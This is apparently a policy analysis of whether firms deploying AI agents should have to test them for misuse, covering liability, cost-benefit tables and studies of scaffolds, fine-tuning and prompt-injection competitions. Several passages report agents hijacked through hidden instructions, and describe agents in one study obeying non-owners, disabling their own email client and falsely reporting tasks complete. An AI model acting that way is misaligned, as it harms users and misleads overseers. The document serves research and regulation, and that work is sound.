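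However, the travel firm can find out much of what it needs to know without access to the model's internals. An employee with a test card could check in perhaps an afternoon whether the payment tool accepts a card in somebody else's name. Hijacking is harder to test, because the employee would have to think like a skilled attacker, but the firm could hire a specialist or ask the developer for help. The difficulty is more serious for a company that has trained the model further, because the training may have changed behaviour the company never thought to check. On balance, the objection is a better reason to limit what small firms must test than to exempt them all.

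Experts are scarce, though, so money would not solve every problem. Williams and colleagues discuss "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its setting. If thousands more companies had to write safety cases, there might be too few qualified people to write them well, and regulators would have less time to read each one.

Requiring every deployer to test could also duplicate work. If 18,000 firms all tested whether the same model would write a phishing email, they would each pay for nearly the same answer. The layered approach avoids most of this waste, because the developer tests what its customers have in common and each customer tests what it has added. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream firm might comply by showing that its version stays within the bounds of the developer's safety case. The travel firm could do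 so only if the developer had stated those bounds, for example by saying that it tested an agent with a browser but no stored payment cards. Firms that bought the same payment tool would still repeat one another's tests unless the tool's maker or one of its customers published the results.

### The developer's leverage

A developer can act against misuse on a larger scale than any travel firm can. It can train a model to refuse harmful requests, look for suspicious patterns across all its customers, vet them before granting access and cut them off if they break the rules. One improvement to the model can protect every product built on it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as the gap between what developers and operators know widens. Trout concludes that developers should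 bear more of the liability.

Trout is concerned with catastrophes, where the argument is persuasive. It is less persuasive for refund fraud, because the travel firm can cap refunds however autonomous its agent is. There are also limits to what a developer can foresee, since a model that someone has combined with new tools may do things its developer never anticipated. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses whether toolmakers are to blame for misuse, and notes that culpability ordinarily requires both the ability to foresee the harm and enough power to prevent it.

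Making developers responsible for everything their customers build would have drawbacks too. Williams and colleagues expect that some developers would ban useful modifications, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they were monitoring them. Many of the controls would also be impractical for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Even so, Williams and colleagues recommend that governments regulate developers first, publish voluntary guidance for everyone, and put duties on downstream firms only if modified models still cause enough harm. As of March 2025, they had found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm.

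A developer that can prevent misuse will not necessarily pay to do so. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that serves several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms then decide how much to add to the safety spending, and finally compete for customers. Tsoy finds that the developer may spend too little, because its spending benefits all the firms and it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The firms tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit.

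Tsoy also assumes that safety data an agency gathers for its own product is more useful there than the developer's general data. An agency's effective amount of safety data is:

effective data = k + (n + 1)^ρ

Here k is the number of examples the agency collects, n is the number the developer collects, and ρ reflects how well the developer's examples carry over to the agency's task. If ρ were one half, about 10,000 of the developer's examples would be worth only 100 of the agency's own. The formula is an assumption, but it illustrates why a developer's work may be a poor substitute for the deployer's.

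Competition may give deployers less reason to prevent misuse than to prevent accidents. In Tsoy's model, it pushes agencies to invest, which could make a duty on deployers seem unnecessary, but the agencies themselves suffer from accidents, through penalties or lost reputation. The accidents are also relatively minor, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. When a fraudster uses the agent to cheat airlines, most of the loss falls on the airlines, and the travel firm may win few customers by preventing it.

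### Deployers who intend harm

A testing duty can do little about deployers who are themselves criminals. A gang could set up its own travel firm, and would be unlikely to report honestly on how well its agent turns stolen cards into cash. Developers can vet customers and withdraw access, and the police can prosecute. But a gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would escape the developer's checks too.

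The duty might make enforcement a little easier, because authorities could penalise a company for offering an untested agent without first having to prove fraud. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should be able to act directly against companies that deliberately remove a model's safeguards, even though developers' terms of use typically forbid this already.

The duty is meant for honest companies whose agents are useful to criminals. Criminals who deploy their own agents will ignore it, but that is no reason to drop it, just as we don't stop inspecting restaurants because poisoners ignore food hygiene rules.

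### Whether liability would be enough

Legislators could instead let companies decide whether to test, and make them pay for the harm if they choose badly. Liability applies only when harm occurs, so nobody has to pay for precautions against dangers that turn out to be imaginary. Legislators also don't have to predict which tests will be useful.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues for liability in place of the EU's complex high-risk categories. In one of its examples, a car park uses AI to read number plates, and the paper argues that the operator should be responsible for avoiding the loss if somebody gets in with a fake plate. It proposes placing liability first on the deployer that adapts an AI system to a purpose, and making developer and deployer jointly liable for some risks that arise as a system keeps learning from its users. The paper therefore supports giving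 deployers an important responsibility, but not having the law prescribe precautions in advance.

Liability is hardly needed in the car park example, because the operator loses its own parking fees. But liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm when other people suffer the loss and the company cannot afford to compensate them. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". If a travel firm with $2 million in assets causes $10 million of harm, it can lose at most a fifth of that amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. Compulsory insurance is one remedy, since a premium based on risk makes the company pay for expected harm in advance, and an insurer might well ask to see a test. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against debts it could never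 pay.

Victims also have to prove their case. Abungu (2026) expects the two sides in American negligence suits to dispute how the harm should be described. The victim will describe the risk broadly, perhaps as fraud through a booking agent, while the company will describe the exact, unusual sequence of events and say that nobody could have foreseen it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that excusing developers because the harm came about in a new or obscure way misplaces responsibility, but courts may disagree. Mozilla (2025) proposes sharing liability among the companies in the supply chain that are shown to be at fault, easing the burden of proof and improving access to evidence. Even with such reforms, somebody would have to sue, and Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, objects to a system in which individuals must bear the cost and stress of litigation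 to make AI companies behave responsibly.

Liability can even discourage testing. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its AI very little can plausibly claim ignorance, whereas one that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself. Rane (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, that the parties who could help foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. If the travel firm's engineers find a way to steal refunds and the firm is slow to fix it, their report could become the airline's strongest evidence in court. A firm that never looked for the flaw would be easier to defend. This disincentive is a better argument for a duty to test than the shortage of assets, because it applies to rich companies as well as poor ones.

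Liability would still be useful alongside a duty to test. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to fix the problems its tests reveal, and liability also covers harms that no rule anticipated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. This applies to both developers and deployers.

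### Testing as paperwork

A company can also comply with a testing duty without learning anything, if it would prefer not to know. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for encouraging this. A regulator can check whether a company ran a test and completed the documents without judging whether the test was any good. For example, the travel firm could ask its agent fifty times to "help me commit fraud", record fifty refusals and file the result.

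A better rule would require the firm to report what harm its testers tried to cause, what skill and tools they had, how long they spent, how often they succeeded and what the firm then changed. The regulator could repeat a few of the tests. But this would take expert staff, whom regulators also find hard to hire, and companies would learn which answers attract attention. The risk that testing becomes paperwork is probably the hardest objection to answer in theory, because the answer depends on how companies and regulators behave.

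### A worked example

Whether a test is worth requiring depends partly on its price. A simple condition is:

q × d × H > c

Here c is the cost of the test, q is the chance that the deployer's configuration adds a route to misuse, and d is the chance that the test leads to a fix. H is the expected harm if the route stays open, allowing for the possibility that no criminal ever finds it. H should exclude what criminals would have stolen by other means.

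All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose a test costs $50,000, q is 2% and d is 50%. The expected benefit is then 1% of H:

- If H is $1 million, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 million = $10,000, and the test is a waste of money.
- If H is $10 million, the benefit is $100,000, twice the cost.

The break-even point is a harm of $5 million.

Suppose the deployer is the firm with $2 million in assets, which would bear only a fifth of the $10 million harm. The test is worth $100,000 to society but only $20,000 to the firm, so the firm will not voluntarily pay $50,000 for it. If its assets cap what it can lose, the test is still worth only $20,000 to the firm when the possible harm grows to $50 million. The gap between the public benefit and the firm's own benefit is therefore widest for the agents that could do the most harm.

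To compare rules, imagine 1,000 deployers. H is $1 million for 900 of them and $10 million for the other 100. Each of the 100 would bear a fifth of the harm.

| Rule | Deployers that test | Cost of tests | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must test | 1,000 | $50 million | $19 million | −$31 million |
| Only the 100 high-harm deployers must test | 100 | $5 million | $10 million | +$5 million |
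| The same rule, but with mistakes in selecting deployers | 170 | $8.5 million | $8.9 million | +$0.4 million |
| No duty | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the third row, the rule covers 80 of the 100 high-harm deployers and wrongly includes 90 of the others. These mistakes eliminate nearly all the gain. If deciding who must test also cost $1,000 per company, the rule would lose $0.6 million and be worse than having no duty.

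The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. If a test cost $8,000, perhaps because developers supplied a ready-made test environment, each high-harm deployer would test voluntarily, because its own gain of $20,000 would exceed the price. A duty limited to those 100 companies would then add nothing. Testing the other 900 would become slightly worthwhile, and a universal duty would add at most $1.8 million, or $2,000 for each of them. Even at the original price of $50,000, the high-harm deployers would test voluntarily if better liability rules or compulsory insurance made them bear more than half of the harm, so the targeted duty would again add nothing.

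If companies treated testing as paperwork, d would fall. If only 5% of the routes led to a fix, the benefit of testing even a high-harm agent would drop to $10,000, and every version of the duty would cost more than it saved. Deployers also often change their prompts, tools and models, and a firm that had to repeat the full test four times a year would spend $200,000. Repeating it would be worthwhile only if the changes brought enough new risk.

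Catastrophes are the hardest case for this method. A 1-in-5,000 chance of adding a route to a $1 billion harm produces the same $100,000 benefit as a 1-in-50 chance of adding a route to a $10 million harm. Insurers might eventually be able to estimate the second probability from fraud losses. It is much harder to see how anyone could tell whether the first is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million, and the result would depend on which figure was used.

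The calculation also omits how a rule would affect the market. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards for developers or deployers increase investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out. Tsoy notes that weak regulation can reduce safety in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which has one developer and one firm. That result does not occur in Tsoy's model, which includes competition between firms and bargaining over fees.

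### Choosing who must test

Since the targeted duty does best at the original prices, how a rule would select companies matters a great deal. Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure and hard to game, and don't cover too many firms. They sketch a series of questions. Is the original model already regulated? If so, has the downstream firm knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way? If not, does the firm have other reasons to believe that its modification could have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large gain in capability on tasks in high-risk domains? A firm that answers yes to either of the last two questions would have to register, and then show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

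The travel firm would probably fall outside a scheme that builds on the regulation of the most powerful models, because it has not tampered with the model's safeguards and card fraud is unlikely to count as an unacceptable risk. A rule aimed at losses of a few million dollars would need to depend on whether the agent can spend money, run code, read sensitive records or write under a trusted name, and whether strangers can use it without proving their identity. The firm knows these facts from its own settings. However, they would be an imperfect guide to risk, and a company might split one agent into two to stay below a threshold.

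They would still have an advantage over asking what a company has "reason to believe", because a company that has avoided looking for ways an agent could be misused can truthfully say it has no reason to believe there are any.

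## Experiments on how deployment changes the risk of misuse

Requiring deployers to test makes sense only if their tests would reveal something that the developer's test of the model did not. Researchers can check this by starting with the same model, changing its scaffold, tools, training or permissions, and measuring how much harmful help the agent gives. If the scores barely changed, the travel firm could use the developer's results instead of paying for its own tests.

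Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model's misuse scores change when a company builds it into an agent, sometimes a lot, though not for every agent and not always upwards. The model's own score still helps a company choose between models, but it is a poor guide to how much misuse the finished agent will allow.

### The same model in different scaffolds

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside each of five scaffolds for scientific work. In one version of the experiment, they made the requests directly. In another, an automated attacker tried repeatedly, adjusting each attempt to the previous reply. Software based on GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers would have helped a wrongdoer.

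When Lee and colleagues simply asked, up to three times per request, GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful help with 2% of the requests. Inside a scaffold called DrugAgent it helped with 72%, and inside one called STELLA with 2% again. The persistent attacker produced these success rates:

| Model | Alone | In the scaffold with the lowest rate | In the scaffold with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% | 76% |
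| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28% | 66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna scored the same when tested alone, so a company comparing them on that test would have had no reason to prefer either. Inside the scaffolds, GPT-5.5 was much easier to misuse than GPT-6-Luna. Under plain requests, GPT-6-Luna gave no more harmful help in any scaffold than it did alone. One scaffold even made GPT-5.2 harder to attack. Across the 20 pairs of model and scaffold, harmful help rose by ten points or more in six pairs under plain requests and in 16 under the persistent attacker.

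Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but a rise from 2% to 60% is far too large to be an accident of sampling. Lee and colleagues ran the persistent attacker only once because of the computing cost, did not have chemists check the answers, and could not tell which part of a scaffold caused the change. They also measured harmful text, not harmful actions.

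*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in research agents, which search for sources and combine them into a report. Its 2,400 hazardous questions cover 12 disciplines, including law and economics. DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of the questions by itself and 12.1% inside a research agent. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had a harm score 168% higher than plain o3's, but the scaffold may not be the only cause, because OpenAI may have trained the research version differently.

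### Studies that found little or no effect

The largest experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found a more reassuring average. Gringras registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models, each tested alone and in three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. Each of these lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. The third scaffold split each question into parts and lowered the score by 7.3 points, largely because the model copies working on the parts often did not receive the multiple-choice options.

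These results are only weak evidence about misuse. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and whether the model refused the right requests. Only 125 of the roughly 2,600 questions put to each model in each configuration were requests that it should have refused. The tools were a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and the model used one in only about a quarter of the runs where they were available. The average effects were small, but individual effects varied widely. On the flattery questions, splitting the task made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

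Two studies of office work had mixed results. *ClawsBench* (2026) compared agents in their developers' own scaffolds with the same models in OpenClaw, a free scaffold that anyone can install. The rate of unsafe actions differed by three points or less for three of the four models, and by ten points for the fourth. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewing step checked its work, but 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. Another showed no detectable difference between scaffolds. Neither study involved criminal misuse, but both suggest that a deployer may learn nothing new from testing a new configuration.

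The null results weaken the case for testing every agent, but they do not show the travel firm how to tell, without testing, whether its own agent is one that hardly changes.

### When the agent has to act

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses a harmful request, but an agent can do some of the work before it refuses, or agree and then fail. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure what agents do. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) used 208 AgentHarm scenarios covering eight kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a judging model scores each run from 0 to 1 by how much of the harmful task the agent completed, and refusals are counted separately.

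According to Gringras, AgentHarm found that leading models were surprisingly compliant when given openly malicious tasks. Some newer models do much better. In a small test in *Enmo Safety* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 completed none of the harmful tasks, with or without an added safety layer. Without the layer, it also refused 77.8% of the harmless tasks.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, using 53 simulated tools. The models either had to choose their own tools, as they would in real use, or were given the right tool for each step. All eight refused less often when they had to choose. GPT-5's refusal rate was 78% when it chose its tools and 91% when it was given them, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking's was 27% and 70%. When asked beforehand, the models nearly always identified the harmful tasks as harmful,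 so failure to recognise the harm does not explain the gap. Ma and colleagues think the effort of planning makes models less cautious, but they did not test this directly.

*SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the user's instruction included a sentence describing the harm, general-purpose models took the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of cases. They did so more often when the harm was apparent only from the screens they visited. A developer that tests only openly harmful instructions would therefore underestimate how often its agent would take harmful actions. The travel firm's fraudster, for example, is unlikely to tell the agent that the cards are stolen, and the evidence may be forty bookings in forty names, spread over several pages.

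### Further training by the deployer

Some deployers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make an agent both better at its job and less safe. After training on code-writing examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 33% more of the ordinary tasks in one test. In a separate test of harmful coding tasks, its success rose by 28% and its refusals fell by 17%.

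How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends on the data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared general collections of instructions and answers with data for single tasks, such as school mathematics problems. Alpaca, a widely used instruction collection, weakened refusals in all 21 trials that used a low-compute training method, across seven models, and raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points. The single-task data mostly changed harmful compliance by a few points. But the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, and repeating the same training with a different random starting point sometimes changed the result by as much as 26 points.

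Training the travel firm's model only to extract dates from hotel emails might well be fine, but if the firm trained it on thousands of helpful conversations with customers, the developer's earlier refusal scores might no longer apply. Because results vary randomly between training runs, the firm would need to test the version it plans to use. A test of a previous version could mislead it, even if both were trained on the same data.

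### Hijacking competitions

Competitions have produced most of the large-scale evidence on hijacking. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and each kind of violation occurred at least once with every model.

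Attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. When the aim was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% through the chat and 36.8% through outside material. A developer that tested only conversations would have missed most of this risk. Participants chose their own route, so the comparison was not controlled, and the better attackers may have preferred one route. Still, the gap is wide, and the travel firm's agent spends much of its time reading outside material.

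*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition devoted to hijacking, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harm and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

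The rates also depended on the kind of agent the model was running. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer screen and 8.9% when it called tools directly. Overall, agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, and coding agents the least, at 2.5%. A single figure for the model would not show these differences, though the ranking of models stayed fairly stable. Attacks that worked on the most robust model also worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, so a developer's test can help a deployer choose which model to buy.

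Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and newer models resist its attacks better. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 24% to 53% against most models from other developers. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) still found successful attacks on even the most robust models it tested, including four versions of Gemini with their external protections switched off. Agents also rarely detect attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and no model refused in more than 1.0% of runs.

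### How scaffolds affect hijacking

*SkillHarm* (2026) found that the model and the scaffold both affect how easily a coding agent is hijacked by harmful instructions planted in the add-on "skills" it loads. GPT-5.4 became harder to hijack when the researchers moved it from OpenAI's own scaffold to OpenCode, a scaffold used for both models. In one of the two attack settings, Claude Opus 4.7 became much easier to hijack when they moved it from Anthropic's scaffold to OpenCode, but it still resisted better there than GPT-5.4 did.

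In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 detected one malicious code repository in all 10 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and in 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. It probably did better in Claude Code because Claude Code gives the model a chance to act on its reasoning before running a command. The order reversed with a different attack and a Sonnet model, which caught all 10 attacks in Copilot CLI and none in Claude Code. A deployer therefore can't rely only on choosing a "safer" scaffold. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) found a smaller difference in a small sample. Attackers corrupted Claude Sonnet 4.5's standing instructions in 21 of 30 cases in OpenClaw and 13 of 30 in Claude Code.

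A safeguard in Fable 5.1 against users who want help with hacking made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. The safeguard is a filter that sends requests flagged as possibly related to cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a strong automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts, all through the older model. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have suggested near immunity, even though the product that customers used was often vulnerable.

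These numbers may overstate the filter's effect, because the filter determined which requests went to which model and may have passed on the harder ones. It made no noticeable difference on the attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Adding another filter that inspected incoming material reduced the strong attacker's success rate to 13%.

### An experiment with real tools and several people

Most of these experiments used simulated tools and one person giving instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own isolated machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all in OpenClaw. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them.

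The researchers describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and accepted an impostor as their owner. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not. In some cases agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge an email or to tamper with data.

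Many of the failures concerned authority, which a test with a single user can hardly measure, because an agent that receives messages only from its user never has to work out whose instructions to follow. Customers, hotels and the firm's own staff can all write to the travel firm's agent at the same mailbox.

*Agents of Chaos* is most useful for revealing kinds of failure that a deployer might not have thought to test for. It cannot show how common these failures are, because Shapira and colleagues chose which cases to describe and had no comparison group. They also gave the agents unrestricted access to the machines they ran on, including administrator rights in some cases, which a careful company would avoid.

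### Changes that lower the risk

Deployers can also make an agent safer than the model it runs on. One simple way is to write safety instructions into the prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's chat product than without them.

Filters can help more. When Anthropic tried attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 browsing scenarios, 2.6% of the attempts succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded with one filter on incoming material and another on outgoing actions. The attacks had been developed against an older model, though, so an attacker who could practise against the filters might do better.

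Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked or misused agent can do, even if the model is completely fooled. *PRISM* (2026) presents a method for working out which tools an agent needs and removing the rest. The method achieved a larger reduction than the best competing method in a measure of the damage that the remaining tools could do. There was no statistically significant loss of success on ordinary tasks, though there may have been a small loss that the experiment could not detect. The results varied little across four models.

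Setting these limits outside the model is better than relying on the model to stay within them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often picked a more powerful tool than the task needed, especially after a temporary failure. If the travel firm's agent can issue refunds only to the original card, no refund will go elsewhere, even if the model complies with a request to send one. A developer's test that left out this limit would overstate the danger.

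### Weak testers and strong attackers

All these scores depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. In Anthropic's coding tests, one automated attacker hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 2.7% of attempts. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version on more varied attacks, the figure rose to 90.9% in the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test scenarios, an advantage that real criminals seldom have, but the gap shows that a low score against a weak attacker is little evidence that an agent can resist a stronger one.

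An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers broke the same model in 0.5% of attempts. Both results can be correct, because the benchmark used selected attacks and counted whether any of several attempts worked, while the competition's rate included thousands of failed attempts.

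Attackers can also improve the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open model hacking puzzles written for secondary school students. They let the system improve by repeating its attempts, taking more steps, rewriting its prompts, training on its own successes or redesigning its workflow. Eight hours of computing on one advanced chip, without outside help, raised its success rate by more than 40% over the starting point.

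Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects. A fraudster can practise for as long as they like on a copy of the agent, but repeated failures against the travel firm's live service could get the account blocked if the firm is watching for such failures.

Scaffolds affect capability as well as refusals. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found substantial differences between seven scaffolds on coding tasks with the model held fixed, and *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study in which the scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points. Gains from better scaffolds may carry over to harmful tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) used general scaffolds with no special tuning and warns that better ones might raise success rates. A deployer that improves its agent for honest customers may therefore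 also improve it for criminals, even if the refusal rate stays the same.

### Other reasons to doubt a score

An agent may look safe because it is incompetent. Ma and colleagues found that some agents appeared to refuse harder tasks more often because they could not plan the steps. In *SEAM*, commercial models did much less harm than open ones, but three of the five completed only 24% to 66% of the matching harmless tasks. If the travel firm later buys a better model, it will lose this sort of safety.

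Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave more cautiously than usual. Anthropic's analysis of the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, found signs that it sometimes recognised evaluations without saying so, but little sign that it deliberately underperformed. Nobody has shown how much recognition changes the results of misuse tests, but a test with a three-email mailbox and an obviously fake bank is easier to recognise than a realistic one. Deployers have an advantage because they can build a test from a copy of their actual service.

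Misuse that succeeds in a simulation may not cause harm in the real world. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with weakened refusals run fake influence campaigns on a simulated social network, where it scored 29.5 out of 32 on one scenario. The normal version of the model refused the task. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were other copies of Claude, so it could not tell whether real people would have believed the messages. Hijacking tests can also exaggerate the danger by showing the attacker the whole conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind.

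The scoring method can also change the results. Gringras found that counting refusals by keywords, instead of using another model as a judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Li and colleagues used doctoral students as expert raters, who agreed only moderately when they gave each dangerous answer one overall harm score. They agreed more when they rated separately how usable the answer was and how much new danger it added.

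### What an ordinary deployer could have done

Some of these tests are within reach of a company like the travel firm, and some are not.

| Type of test | Cost or effort | Access | Feasible for an ordinary deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with and without the scaffold (Lee and colleagues) | 900 runs to compare one agent with its model, plus the persistent attacker | ordinary paid access to the model | yes, with expert help to judge specialised answers |
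| Refusals before and after fine-tuning | two rounds of the same test for each trained version | the trained model | yes |
| Known hijacking attacks (Dziemian and colleagues) | staff time to adapt the scenarios | free test software, but few of the attacks | partly |
| A public hijacking competition | $40,000 to $171,800 in prizes, plus organisers and judges | hundreds of skilled participants | no, unless it joins someone else's |
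| Real tools and several people (Shapira and colleagues) | twenty people over two weeks | isolated machines and separate accounts | yes, on a smaller scale |
| A model with its refusals weakened | moderate computing | a version that only the developer has, unless the model is open | rarely |

The first test is small enough to repeat. Lee and colleagues used 50 requests in three phrasings, with three tries each, for a total of 450 runs of an agent and 450 of the model alone. A travel firm could write fifty requests about cards and refunds instead of chemicals, and could judge the answers itself because it knows its business. Answers on specialised subjects take longer to assess. In the study by Li and colleagues, experts needed about an hour and a half to assess each answer, plus more than half an hour for every round of review, so a hundred answers would take at least 200 hours.

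Computing costs little by comparison. If an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour, the eight hours that Wei and colleagues used would cost $24. Designing the improvements is the difficult part. A deployer can also train a closed model on its own successes only if the developer offers fine-tuning.

Hijacking tests are the hardest for deployers to do well. Dziemian and colleagues released their test software without most of the successful attacks, but they shared the full data with government institutes in Britain and the United States and offer to run all the attacks on request. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that researchers rarely publish strong automated attackers, for fear of misuse, and that the only one available had a very low success rate even against older models. A travel firm that used it could get a good result even if its agent were easy to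 hijack.

A developer such as Anthropic can hire Gray Swan and test a version of its model that does not refuse, but it does not have the travel firm's mailbox, refund rules or customers. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) comes close to showing what happens when a developer also takes over the scaffold. It compared Kimi K2.5 in ordinary OpenClaw with KimiClaw, a hosted service that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, built on the same scaffold. The risks differed clearly even though the model was the same, so testing one would not have been a reliable substitute for testing the other.

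## What agents already in use show

The case for a new duty to test would be weaker if deployers already tested their agents. Most companies publish too little to show whether they do, but cases of actual misuse provide more evidence. In several from 2026, attackers exploited weaknesses that the deployer could probably have found with a simple test before launch.

### What companies publish about their agents

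Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, from its price to its safety tests, in public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies. They did not test the agents themselves. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

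The sample favours large companies. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept agents that could do general work, needed little setup and came from a prominent company or attracted wide public interest. A $1 billion valuation was one way to meet the last criterion. The travel firm's agent would not have qualified, because it does only one job. The Index mostly describes companies that can afford to test, and smaller deployers may behave differently.

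It also calls every company that makes an agent a "developer", whether or not the company trained the model. Many of these companies are deployers in the sense used here. Apart from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies, most rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card (a published safety report) for the agent itself | 4 |
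| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |

The four system cards cover ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though one case study in the same paper counts only two cards. The company that published each card had also trained the model. No company in the sample that built only on other companies' models had published one.

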